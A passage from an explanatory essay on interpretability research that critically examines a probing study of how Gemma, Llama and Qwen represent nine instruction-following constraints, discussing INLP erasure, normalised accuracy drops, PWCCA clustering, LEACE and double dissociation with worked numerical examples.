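Suppose the nine tasks share nothing, so that each has its own direction at right angles to the others, and each specialist scores 0.90. The best single direction for a general probe is then the average of the nine, scaled to length one, which picks up a third of each task's signal. If the noise in the activations is normally distributed and equally strong in every direction, the general probe would score about 0.67. If all nine tasks instead shared a single direction, it would score 0.90 as well.

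So a general probe can score well above chance even when the tasks share no direction. The measured accuracies of 0.63 to 0.72 are close to what separate directions would give, provided the specialist probes were accurate. Where a specialist probe was weak, a general probe could outperform it just because it had more training data.

Transfer between tasks was also weak. When a probe trained on one task worked on another, the two tasks usually called for similar skills. This supports the idea of separate skills, but accuracy can understate transfer. A linear probe passes a response if its score, w·x + b, is above zero. Suppose formal and informal texts have higher values of w·x than texts with word limits. A word-count probe might then pass every response in the register task and have an accuracy of 0.5, even if w still ranks the good responses above the bad ones. AUROC, which Heo and colleagues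 used, depends only on the ranking and would detect this transfer.

The researchers also compared the constraint tasks with open-ended text to test whether the probes detected information about constraints or only general properties of language. Llama's signals were specific to constraints, while Qwen's relied heavily on features of ordinary language modelling. Models with more constraint-specific signals also showed better transfer between tasks.

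This last result fits the paper's conclusion slightly poorly, because a shared mechanism would produce a signal that is specific to constraints and works across tasks. Rocchetti and Ferrara reject that reading and think larger models organise their separate skills better and keep them more distinct from general language processing. The comparison cannot decide between these views, because it covers only three models, which differ in developer and training as well as size.

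### Erasing a task with INLP

Even when a probe for one task transfers weakly to another, the two tasks could still share some information. To measure this, Rocchetti and Ferrara erased the information for one task and retested the other task's probe.

The erasing method is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Null It Out* to remove properties such as gender from the vectors that represent words and texts. INLP first trains a linear classifier to predict the property. For a yes-or-no property, the classifier has a single weight vector w, and projecting w out of the data makes that classifier useless. But a new classifier can often predict the property from another direction, so INLP trains a new one on the projected data, removes that direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier can predict the property.

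Suppose successful responses have activations near (1, 1) and failed ones near (−1, −1). A classifier that reads only the first number, with w = (1, 0), separates them perfectly. Projecting out w leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which a second classifier can still separate. Projecting out (0, 1) as well leaves (0, 0) in both cases, so a classifier can no longer separate them. If the first classifier's w had pointed along the diagonal, projecting it out would have removed the whole difference in one round, so the number of rounds depends partly on which directions the classifiers find.

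The removed directions span the rowspace, which holds the information that the classifiers used. The nullspace contains every direction at right angles to the rowspace. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each new classifier's direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so each round of a yes-or-no task removes exactly one more dimension.

In the main test on word vectors, a linear classifier at first distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network trained on the same projected vectors still reached 85.0%. INLP therefore removes the information a linear classifier can use, but much other information about the target property can survive.

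Ravfogel and colleagues found that gender was spread over dozens to hundreds of directions, although people often think of it as a single contrast between "he" and "she". A task's rowspace in the nine-task study may also contain many directions, so the study does not assume one direction per task.

### From a rowspace to a normalised drop

To measure how much task A depends on task B, Rocchetti and Ferrara proceeded as follows:

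1. They ran INLP on task B until the accuracy of its probes fell below 0.55, which gave them B's rowspace and nullspace.
2. They projected the activations from task A onto B's nullspace, deleting everything that lies in B's rowspace.
3. They tested A's probe on the projected activations and compared its accuracy with the original accuracy.

How much A's probe loses depends on the angle between its direction and B's rowspace. Suppose A's probe has the direction (1, 0), successful responses in task A have the activation (1, 0), and B's rowspace is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the activation and B's direction is 0.6, so projecting out B's direction leaves (1, 0) − 0.6(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). The output of A's probe falls from 1 to 0.64. It would stay at 1 if B's direction were at right angles to A's, and fall to 0 if the two directions were the same.

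Some probes start out more accurate than others, so Rocchetti and Ferrara divide the loss by the amount the probe had to lose. They call the result NormDrop, the normalised accuracy drop:

NormDrop = (base accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (base accuracy − 0.5)

A fall from 0.90 to 0.70, for example, gives 0.20/0.40 = 0.5.

The division makes strong and weak probes comparable, but it also magnifies noise in the weak ones. A probe that falls from 0.60 to 0.55 has a NormDrop of 0.5, even though its accuracy fell by only five points. The general probe scored 0.63 in Qwen, which suggests that weak signals are more of a concern in that model. A moderate NormDrop there could reflect a few test responses whose classification happened to change.

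### Few links, and different ones in each model

Nine tasks give 72 ordered pairs in each model. For most pairs, removing one task's rowspace had little effect on the other task's probe. Most of the links that Rocchetti and Ferrara found were stronger in one direction than in the other.

In Llama, the topic probe depended on the information for sentiment and for term exclusion. The dependencies the researchers single out involve topic and word count in Gemma, and register in Qwen. If such links came from the nature of the tasks, they should recur from model to model, but they don't form a common pattern. It also isn't obvious why a probe for whether a text is about sports should need the information for whether it avoids the word "dog". The researchers believe that each model organises its skills in its own way. They may be right, but with 72 pairs per model, some of the larger drops may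 also be due to chance or to quirks of the datasets.

The researchers also erased the information that the general probe uses, and this had only a small effect on the specialist probes. This is the paper's most direct test for a universal signal. If such a signal exists, a probe trained on all nine tasks should find it, and erasing it should reduce every specialist probe to chance accuracy.

Nine separate directions would give the same result. In the earlier calculation, the general probe uses the average of the nine directions. Projecting out this average removes only a ninth of the signal for each task, so a specialist probe that scored 0.90 would still score about 0.89. The general probe's modest accuracy and the small effect of removing it are therefore consistent. Both count against the idea that a single linear signal is the main signal in every task, though they concern only what probes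 can detect.

### Early layers for structure, late layers for meaning

Structural constraints, such as word count, became readable to the probes in early layers, and semantic ones, such as topic, in later layers. This is plausible because a text's length depends little on its meaning, whereas the model must process the words to judge their topic. The difference in depth is also evidence against a single checking step that serves every task, although a later step could still collect the results.

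An earlier study by the same researchers, *How Instruction-Tuning Imparts Length Control* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2025), compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on prompts such as "Generate a sentence using exactly N words". Instruction tuning greatly improved length control, and the attention heads that became more helpful were mainly in later layers. This pattern was clearest in English. In Italian, the heads contributed less and the final MLP layers contributed more.

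The researchers used direct logit attribution to measure how much each component helped. This method shows how much a component's output directly raises the score of each token the model writes. They averaged these amounts over the response, reversing the sign for tokens past the requested number of words. A component therefore gets credit for promoting any word before the limit, even if the component has nothing to do with counting.

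The two findings are compatible. A model could represent a text's length in its early layers but use that information only in later layers, to determine whether to stop. Direct logit attribution would miss the early layers' contribution because it excludes any effect a component has through later components. Another relevant difference is that the 2025 study examined responses the model wrote itself, while the nine-task study recorded activations on responses supplied to it.

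### Before, during and after the response

Rocchetti and Ferrara tracked the accuracy of the probes through the text to find out when a model registers compliance. Accuracy stayed at chance throughout the prompt, rose sharply when the response began, levelled off in the body of the response, and was highest at the token that marks the end. They conclude that models monitor a constraint while writing and check the result at the end, rather than planning for it beforehand.

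The swap makes the first part of this result almost inevitable. The same prompt comes before both successful and failed responses, and a transformer processes the prompt without seeing the tokens that follow. If each prompt has equal numbers of good and bad responses, its activations cannot show which kind follows. A probe on those activations would score 0.5 even if the model had planned a five-word sentence in detail, because the response paired with the prompt could be a 20-word sentence from another source.

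This also explains the apparent conflict with Heo and colleagues, who could predict compliance before the response began. They used the models' own responses, and some prompts lead to failure more often than others, so the prompt carries information about the outcome. Stolfo and colleagues took their steering vectors from the last token of the prompt, which also shows that before a model starts writing, it represents what it has to do. The nine-task study does not address whether such a representation works as a plan.

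Probe results from within the response are more informative, because a probe can succeed there only if the activations reflect how the response relates to the prompt. The two studies differ on these results. Heo and colleagues found that their probes were close to guessing halfway through the response (AUROC 0.54 to 0.58) and good again at the end (0.72 to 0.86). They suggest that activations in the middle of a response are mostly about the next token. Swapped responses may be easier to recognise midway, since a sports article is plainly wrong for a business prompt long before it ends.

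A model that only kept track of the text so far, without separately checking it against the instructions, would also show a similar rise in accuracy at the end, because the evidence for some constraints is complete only then. For example, a sentence can be within a ten-word limit at its fifth word and break it at its eleventh, and a word the prompt asked for can appear at any point.

### Grouping the tasks by rowspace

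Rocchetti and Ferrara also compared the rowspaces directly, using projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA). Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) introduced PWCCA in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* to compare the layers of neural networks. The method pairs directions in one set of activations with directions in another so that the activations along each pair are as strongly correlated as possible. It then averages the correlations, giving more weight to the directions that account for more of the first set. A plain average would count directions that contain mostly noise as much as the important ones, making two representations look less alike than they are.

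For the nine tasks, the researchers pooled test activations from the layers where each task's best linear probe worked. They projected this pool onto two tasks' rowspaces and used PWCCA to compare the results. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance, and a clustering algorithm then joined the closest tasks into groups. No two tasks were very close in any of the models. These are the main groups:

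| Model | Groups of tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemma | Term inclusion, term exclusion, topic and toxicity |
| | Character count, word count, JSON, register and sentiment |
| Llama | Character count alone |
| | Register, JSON, term inclusion and topic |
| | Toxicity, term exclusion, sentiment and word count |
| Qwen | Term exclusion and toxicity |
| | Register and topic |
| | Term inclusion and sentiment |
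| | Character count, word count and JSON |

Rocchetti and Ferrara see some recurring skills in these groups. They note that term exclusion is grouped with toxicity, perhaps because both involve filtering something out. The structural tasks, which they also describe as going together, share a group only in Gemma and Qwen. In Llama, character count, word count and JSON are in three different groups.

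Term exclusion and toxicity are the only pair of tasks that shares a group in all three models. Of the 36 pairs, 16 share a group in Gemma, 12 in Llama and 6 in Qwen. If the groups kept their sizes but their members were assigned at random, about 0.9 pairs would share a group in all three models (36 × 16/36 × 12/36 × 6/36), so one such pair is no evidence of common skill categories. The models may organise their skills differently, or the clustering may be too unstable to reveal much about any of them.

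The large distances between tasks are more convincing than the groups. Rocchetti and Ferrara interpret a similarity of 0 as rowspaces at right angles and 1 as identical rowspaces, but PWCCA measures correlation in the data, not the angle between directions. Two directions at right angles can still have a high similarity, for instance if formal texts in the pool also tend to be long. Such accidental correlations would make tasks look more alike, yet no two tasks came out very close, which suggests that their rowspaces hold different information.

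Morcos and colleagues also note that the measure is not symmetric. Its weights come from the first of the two sets, so comparing topic with register can give a different value from comparing register with topic. A clustering tree uses one distance for each pair and cannot show these differences, so it is poorly suited to showing the one-way links in the ablation results.

### Skills instead of a checker

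Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that instruction-following is the "skillful coordination" of many linguistic abilities and that models have no single, abstract process for checking constraints. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. The probes detected no strong linear signal common to the nine tasks, but none of the experiments tested how a model would select and combine the skills a prompt needs.

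The researchers acknowledge some of these gaps. Each of their prompts sets only one constraint, and they suggest testing prompts with several, such as a request for a formal email of under 50 words that does not use the word "meeting". A model would then have to use skills for style, length and vocabulary at once, and experimenters could see whether those skills interfere with each other. The researchers also note that nine tasks cannot represent everything people ask of a model.

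They also admit that the method is limited because it sometimes projects activations from one layer onto a rowspace found in another. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so directions keep some of their meaning from layer to layer, but they can also shift. If the sentiment direction in layer 10 has shifted by layer 25, projecting out the layer 10 direction would fail to remove the sentiment information there, and the method would miss a real dependency.

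Rocchetti and Ferrara expect this problem to be small, for two reasons. First, they describe a rowspace as the main directions of variance, which should be fairly stable across layers. But INLP picks directions because they predict the label, and activations may vary very little along them. Second, they argue that the clustering groups related tasks across distant layers. This is weak support because the groups agree so little between models.

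The researchers call their experiments diagnostic. They propose building steering vectors from the rowspaces to test whether the directions the probes use also affect what the models write.

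## Does removing information from a probe show what the model uses?

Rocchetti and Ferrara describe their erasure experiment as a causal ablation, but they measured its effect only on probes, not on the models' output. If erasing one task's directions makes another task's probe less accurate, the two probes use overlapping directions. This overlap links the model's abilities on the two tasks only if the model relies on those directions when it generates text.

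### Readable but unused

A probe can detect a property that the model doesn't use. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and later layers don't have to remove what earlier ones added, so information used by an early layer may still be present in the last one. Properties also overlap, so activations that represent the words of a sentence carry some information about its length, whether or not later layers use it.

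In the nine-task study, probes were most accurate at the token that marks the end of the response, and Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that the model may verify its finished work there. But the activations at that token exist only once the model takes the token as input, and in ordinary use generation stops before then. Information that a probe reads there cannot have affected the response, though it could affect a later turn. The rowspaces come from each task's best linear probe. If some of those probes read the end token, the dependencies between them involve activations that come too late to influence compliance.

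In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by erasing the property and then checking the model's predictions. They studied BERT, an older language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. They used INLP to erase a grammatical property from BERT's final representation of each word, passed the result to the part of BERT that predicts words, and counted the correct predictions. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed. In the version below, BERT could also see the word it had to predict, so the intact model was right 94% of the time.

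| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure (always guessing the commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
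| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify phrase boundaries well, but removing that information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing a property harmed BERT's predictions.

BERT does make some use of phrase boundaries, however. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word and erased phrase-boundary information from earlier layers, erasing it in the middle of the network hurt predictions most, though the losses were not large. With the word hidden, probes read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but erasing it did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. The layer where a probe works best may therefore not be where the model most uses the information. This may be a problem for the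 nine-task study, which takes its rowspaces from the best probes.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with the direction of a truth probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in each feature would shift the model between "True" and "False". The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%.

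Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones did (0.24 against 0.05). An experimenter who measured only the probe would have mistaken the less influential features for the important ones.

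The contrast was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, with 12.2% of answers flipped against 8.5%. Almost all the flips were from "True" to "False", so the shared features seem to carry evidence for "True" rather than obedience to the instruction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a sharper contrast in Llama 3.2 1B, where removing features that belonged only to the probe's circuit flipped none of the model's outputs for any of four concepts.

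### Recognising a suitable text and writing one

The probes in the nine-task study use activations from a fixed set of responses. A transformer computes the same activations for a text whether it is writing the text or only reading it, so using fixed responses is not a flaw in itself. It only changes which texts the probes are applied to.

A model that fails to write a ten-word sentence may well write eleven words. The swapped failures, however, are complete, successful answers to other prompts. A probe trained on them learns to detect whether a text fits a prompt, which may involve different information from producing the text. For example, a model that has written nine words of a ten-word sentence needs to end it with the next word, and a signal that a finished 20-word sentence is too long doesn't help it do that. Heo and colleagues labelled responses that the models had written themselves,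 so their labels at least record the models' own successes and failures.

The paper's main text also gives an example of a failed JSON response that does not match the swapping procedure, because it lacks braces and is not valid JSON. If the data included such cases, the JSON probe could do well without using information from the prompt. Probes for JSON, term exclusion and both kinds of length exceeded 90% accuracy within the first few layers, which is surprisingly early for a comparison between request and response. Training the same probes on responses without prompts would show whether the responses alone are enough to predict the label.

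The fixed responses are also why chance accuracy before the response is not evidence against planning. Using the model's own responses only partly solves this, because if a model answers the same prompt ten times and complies six times, the activations before all ten responses are identical. A probe at that position can at best predict how often the model complies with each prompt.

A better test of planning would alter the activations before the response and check whether the response changes, for example in length. Experiments show that such interventions can change short answers. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* swapped activations at the keywords of an instruction in three Llama models. Swaps in early layers often changed the answer, but swaps after a certain layer rarely did. By that layer, later positions in the prompt presumably already contained the relevant information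 from the keywords.

Tiwari and colleagues also made their changes at the last token of the prompt, and they cite earlier work in which probes could read a model's instructed answer before the model gave it. These results show that activations before a response can help determine whether it complies. They don't show that a model plans a 50-word paragraph, since a one-word answer requires little planning.

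### What INLP removes besides its target

INLP can delete information about other properties along with its target. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may use a correlated feature even when the target's own features allow perfect accuracy. Suppose a probe has to predict gender from biographies, and the hardest examples lie at +1 and −1 on a gender axis and at +0.5 and −0.5, respectively, on a profession axis. A boundary based on gender alone is at a distance of 1 from each example, while a slanted boundary that also uses profession is at a distance of √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12. A classifier that maximises this distance will choose the slanted boundary, and INLP will then delete some of the information about profession.

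In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, INLP removed more of the main task's features as the task became more correlated with the erased concept, until the main-task classifier performed at chance. Even a classifier that did not use the concept could lose accuracy, so erasing a concept can make a model appear to depend on it when it does not.

Such a correlation could easily arise in the nine-task data. The model usually assigns a low probability to text that doesn't fit its prompt. Probes for several tasks might detect this low probability, and erasing that information for one task would then harm the others, whether or not the model uses it to check constraints.

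The number of directions removed also matters, because removing enough directions of any kind damages the model's performance. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated amnesic probing for the first three properties in the table above. For syntactic dependency, BERT's accuracy fell to 8.7% after INLP and to 4.7% after the same number of random projections. For fine part of speech, it fell to 14.6% and 4.9%, respectively. INLP used 779 projections for syntactic dependency and 765 for fine part of speech, on vectors with 768 entries, so little of the original activations can have remained. INLP did more harm than the random control only for coarse part of speech.

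Rocchetti and Ferrara don't report the size of their rowspaces or a control with random subspaces of equal size. For a rough estimate of the effect of size, suppose a probe scores 0.90, another task's rowspace contains 300 unrelated directions, and noise is normally distributed and equally strong in every direction. Removing those directions would lower the score to about 0.89 in Llama, which has 4,096 dimensions, and to about 0.85 in Qwen, which has 896. The normalised drops would be 0.02 and 0.12. The rowspace's size alone probably can't explain a very large drop, but it could produce a faint link between tasks, especially in Qwen.

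There are more economical ways to erase a property. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses, exactly when all classes have the same average activation. It therefore makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. The method first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction (whitening), then projects out whatever correlates with the label, and finally reverses the rescaling:

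x' = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

Here m is the average activation, W does the whitening, P selects the directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction in the whitened space for a yes-or-no label. It would therefore remove the same small amount for each of the nine tasks, whereas INLP may remove dozens of directions for one task and a few for another.

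The result can depend heavily on the erasure method. In experiments by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, erasing syntactic dependency lowered BERT's accuracy by 85 percentage points with INLP but only 7 with LEACE. The 7-point loss is better evidence that BERT uses syntactic dependency, because the same number of random projections lowered accuracy by less than one point. *LEACE* also repeated amnesic probing with 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly readable, while LEACE removed 17. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

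LEACE also makes it practical to erase a property from every layer of a larger model. Erasing part-of-speech information throughout LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas random erasure left it at 0.69. As with INLP, a non-linear classifier may still find the property after erasure.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared intervention methods by how completely they removed a property and how little they disturbed others. In tests on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs, no method was reliable in every layer. Methods that only delete a property, including INLP, did much worse than methods that change its value, for example from singular to plural.

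But Canby and colleagues don't think this invalidates the whole approach. Earlier critics showed that a model could learn to use a property again after it was erased, but that doesn't show that the original model was still using it. The more reliable interventions also had larger effects on BERT's output, as one would expect if BERT uses the property.

### When a probe fails but the information remains

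A drop in a probe's accuracy doesn't always mean that the information is gone. In an example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), the activations contain the same yes-or-no value twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first entry. Projecting that entry out leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read the second entry perfectly. Jiang also tested small models trained to count nested brackets or to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed one probe's direction, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked.

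Rocchetti and Ferrara train new classifiers for the task they erase, but they use the original probe to calculate NormDrop, which measures whether the erasure harms a second task. A NormDrop of 1 could therefore occur even if the second task's information is intact and a new probe could read it from other directions.

The old probe can also fail simply because a projection moves every score below the probe's threshold. Suppose the probe labels responses good if they score above 5, and good responses score 6 and bad ones 4. If a projection shrinks every score by a fifth, these become 4.8 and 3.2. The probe now labels every response bad, so its accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5 and NormDrop is 1, even though good and bad responses are still easy to separate. The published formula projects the activations without first subtracting their average, so this could happen unless the researchers centred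 the data beforehand. LEACE avoids the problem by leaving the average unchanged.

It is less clear what surviving information shows about the model. If later layers read only the first entry of (y, y), the model will fail after the projection even though the second entry is intact. In an ordinary sense, the model did depend on the first entry. Under Jiang's stricter standard, a test of necessity must leave the value unreadable by any linear probe. Jiang ran INLP until new probes failed, then deleted the resulting subspace inside the running model. This lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, while deleting random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 0.03. For one of the models, removing a single direction had lowered accuracy on the odd-or-even task by only 0.02%. INLP can therefore be informative when the experimenter checks the erasure, measures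 the model's output and uses random subspaces of equal size as a control.

### Layers and weak probes

Rocchetti and Ferrara sometimes project out a rowspace in a different layer from the one where they found it, which could hide much of a real link. If the direction for sentiment turns by 60 degrees between the two layers, projecting out the old direction removes only a quarter of the signal along the new one (cos² 60° = 0.25). The problem is probably worst for pairs such as word count and topic, because their best probes tend to be at very different depths. If models use separate skills, one would also expect these pairs to look independent.

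Rocchetti and Ferrara expect rowspaces to be stable enough across layers that learning a projection in one layer and applying it in another won't matter much. A direct check would be to apply the projection in the new layer and test whether a fresh probe can still read the erased task there. Elazar and colleagues avoided the issue by learning and applying each projection in the same layer. Jiang found a large mismatch between layers in Mamba, which is not a transformer. Reading the running sum one block too early gave a vector that differed from the right one by 31% in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

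NormDrop also magnifies small changes in weak probes, but this probably affects only a few tasks. NormDrop uses the best linear probes, which typically reached accuracies of 0.85 to 0.95 within the response. Qwen's topic and toxicity probes average only 0.60 and 0.62, but those averages cover all layers and include positions before the response, where the study's design holds accuracy near chance.

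### Which findings survive

Most of these problems would tend to make the tasks look more dependent on one another than they are. INLP can delete too much, a large rowspace can do damage through its size alone, and a shifted score or a weak probe can exaggerate a small change. Rocchetti and Ferrara still found few strong links, so the general lack of links is more credible than any particular link, such as the one from sentiment to topic in Llama. The mismatch between layers is the main reason for caution about this conclusion, since it could hide links between tasks probed at different depths.

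Comparing general and specialist probes avoids most of these problems, because it requires no erasure and can be done within a single layer. In all three models, the general probe did not reach the specialists' peak accuracy. This supports the claim that no single linear direction separates good from bad responses equally well in all nine tasks. The result is fairly strong because the mismatched texts should all have been somewhat improbable under the model, which alone could have produced a common signal.

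Removing information from a probe shows only what probes can read in supplied texts. Finding out what a model uses requires changing the model as it runs, and some evidence of this kind agrees with the probe result. *Weight Patching* restored 2,000 neurons identified for one kind of IFEval instruction and tested the model on six kinds. Performance typically recovered most on the kind for which the neurons had been identified.

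## Why would one task depend on another but not the reverse?

Rocchetti and Ferrara found that most links between tasks ran mainly in one direction. They suggest that a task that depends on several others may be a composite, which needs several skills at once. For example, a model that can no longer count syllables will get a haiku about winter wrong, but a model that can no longer write about winter can still count syllables, so writing the haiku depends on counting but not the reverse.

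This interpretation fits experiments on a running model. If an early layer counts syllables and a later one uses the count to end each line, ablating the early layer harms both syllable counting and haiku writing, while ablating the later one harms only haiku writing. However, the nine-task study tested only probes on recorded activations, so the order in which the model uses its skills doesn't affect the results.

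### Two tasks that share a direction

An example with two perpendicular directions, e₁ and e₂, shows how a one-way link can arise. In task A, good responses average +1 along e₁ and bad ones average −1, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The two classes don't differ along e₂. The best linear probe for A scores 0.841, the chance that the noise leaves a response on the correct side of zero.

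Task B has the same difference along e₁ and another along e₂, where good responses average +2, bad ones average −2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The means and the noise are both twice as large as along e₁, so e₂ separates the classes equally well. A probe that combines the two directions scores 0.921.

INLP on task A removes e₁ and stops, because e₂ has no information about A. On task B, it first removes the slanted direction that B's best probe uses. A new classifier can still score 0.77 on what remains, well above Rocchetti and Ferrara's stopping threshold of 0.55. INLP therefore removes a second direction, which makes B's rowspace the whole plane.

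| | Accuracy of A's probe | Accuracy of B's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.841 | 0.921 |
| A's rowspace removed | 0.500 | 0.841 |
| B's rowspace removed | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Removing B's information eliminates all of A's above-chance accuracy (a NormDrop of 1.0), while removing A's information eliminates only 19% of B's (0.19). By the study's definition, A depends heavily on B, and B depends only slightly on A. Yet both probes use e₁, which is the only signal for A.

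One task can therefore depend on another asymmetrically even if the two share representations, although the paper's abstract contrasts these by reporting "sparse asymmetric dependencies rather than shared representations". The scarcity of strong links is evidence against a mechanism common to all nine tasks, but their one-way direction is not.

In this example, the simple task A also appears to depend on the composite task B, which is the opposite of what the composite reading would predict. B is composite because it uses A's signal and one more, e₂. Erasing everything B's probes can use therefore erases all of A's signal, but erasing A's signal leaves B with e₂. In Llama, the topic probe depended on the information for sentiment. If the same geometry explains that link, topic is the task with less signal of its own, not a composite that draws on sentiment.

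The probes for topic and word count in Gemma, and for register in Qwen, each depended on several other tasks. A composite task might produce this pattern, but so would a task with no signal beyond what it shares with the others. Suppose all nine tasks used one common signal and eight of them also had a signal of their own. Erasing the information for any of those eight would then make the ninth task's probe fail. Erasing the general probe's information should also make it fail. That erasure had little effect on most of the specialist probes, but not necessarily on all of them.

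The apparent strength of the asymmetry depends on the scale of e₂. Suppose B's means along e₂ are ±1 and the noise is 1. Both probes score the same as before, because the signal-to-noise ratio hasn't changed. But B's classes now differ exactly along the diagonal between e₁ and e₂, so INLP removes that diagonal and finds nothing more. A's accuracy falls only to 0.760, a NormDrop of 0.24, compared with 0.19 for B. The one-way link has almost disappeared, although the activations carry as much information about each task as before.

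LEACE would give 0.24 and 0.19 at either scale, because it whitens the activations first. Repeating the nine-task experiment with LEACE would show how many of the one-way links are due to INLP.

### Large rowspaces and hard tasks

Two tasks can also have a one-way link because INLP removes many more directions for one than for the other. Suppose task A in Qwen has a rowspace of 300 dimensions and an unrelated task B has a rowspace of 5. By the earlier estimate, erasing A's rowspace produces a NormDrop of 0.12 in B, while erasing B's produces less than 0.01 in A. B then seems to depend weakly on A.

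Unequal difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose two tasks overlap so evenly that removing either one's directions halves the other's signal. The easy task has means of ±3 and the hard one ±0.5, both with a noise standard deviation of 1. Halving the signal lowers the easy task's accuracy from 0.999 to 0.933 and the hard task's from 0.691 to 0.599. The normalised drops are 0.13 and 0.48. Normalising corrects for how far each probe starts above chance, but the easy task's drop is still smaller because its remaining signal is large relative to the noise.

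In the nine-task study, this effect was probably modest. The best probes typically scored between 0.85 and 0.95 within the response, and halving the signal at those two accuracies gives drops of 0.43 and 0.35. Still, topic had the lowest average probe accuracy in all three models (0.66 in Gemma, 0.69 in Llama and 0.60 in Qwen), and it was a dependent task in Gemma and Llama. Difficulty is a less likely explanation for word count in Gemma and register in Qwen, whose average probe accuracies rank near the middle in those models.

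A hard task can also look unrelated to an easy one when it isn't. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones failed on harder tasks, where the activations for true and false statements remained "highly entangled". If the two classes are mixed, no linear probe from another task can separate them, so a probe's failure to transfer is weak evidence that the model represents the tasks separately.

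### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they study people with brain damage. If damage to one area disrupts task X but not task Y, they call the result a single dissociation. This can happen even if both tasks use the same parts of the brain, because X may be harder. Suppose both tasks draw on one resource, and X needs 80% of it while Y needs 30%. A patient with 50% left will fail at X but manage Y.

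A second patient, with damage somewhere else, who manages X but fails at Y would be stronger evidence. Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern "double dissociation" in 1955. In the textbook example, some patients understand speech but struggle to produce it, while others speak fluently but understand little. A single resource cannot explain both kinds of patient if each task needs a fixed amount of it, because if X needs more than Y, anyone with enough for X also has enough for Y.

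The equivalent test on a language model is a crossed ablation. The experimenter ablates the components that matter most for X, then separately those that matter most for Y, and scores both tasks each time. If the tasks differed only in difficulty, the same task's score would drop more in both cases. If each ablation lowers the score more on the task it targets, the two tasks must differ in some other way.

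*Weight Patching* provides similar evidence. Restoring the neurons found for one kind of IFEval instruction typically helped that kind most. If only difficulty mattered, the same easy instructions should have recovered best whichever neurons the experimenters restored.

Critics of double dissociation have raised several objections, and most of them apply to networks as well:

- **Tasks can respond differently to the amount of damage.** Suppose mild damage lowers X from 90% to 70% and Y from 90% to 85%, while severe damage lowers X to 50% and Y to 30%. The mildly damaged patient is worse at X and the severely damaged one is worse at Y, although they differ only in how much damage they have.
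- **One system can fail in different ways.** Two tasks may use the same network throughout but rely on some of its connections more than others. Damage in different places can then produce opposite patterns without there being a separate module for each task.
- **Selection can create the pattern.** Anyone who examines enough patients, or enough sets of components, will find some striking pairs by chance.
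- **The tasks may still share a great deal.** Suppose A and B share one direction and each has another of its own, all equally informative. Removing A's own direction lowers A from 0.921 to 0.841 and leaves B unchanged, and removing B's does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, but removing the shared direction harms both tasks.

An experimenter can address some of these objections by damaging the same model repeatedly, matching the number of components removed, testing on new prompts and comparing the results with random ablations. But these controls do not rule out partial sharing. A double dissociation shows that each task needs something the other needs less. Showing that the tasks share nothing would require much more evidence.

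### Crossed ablations for two kinds of grammar

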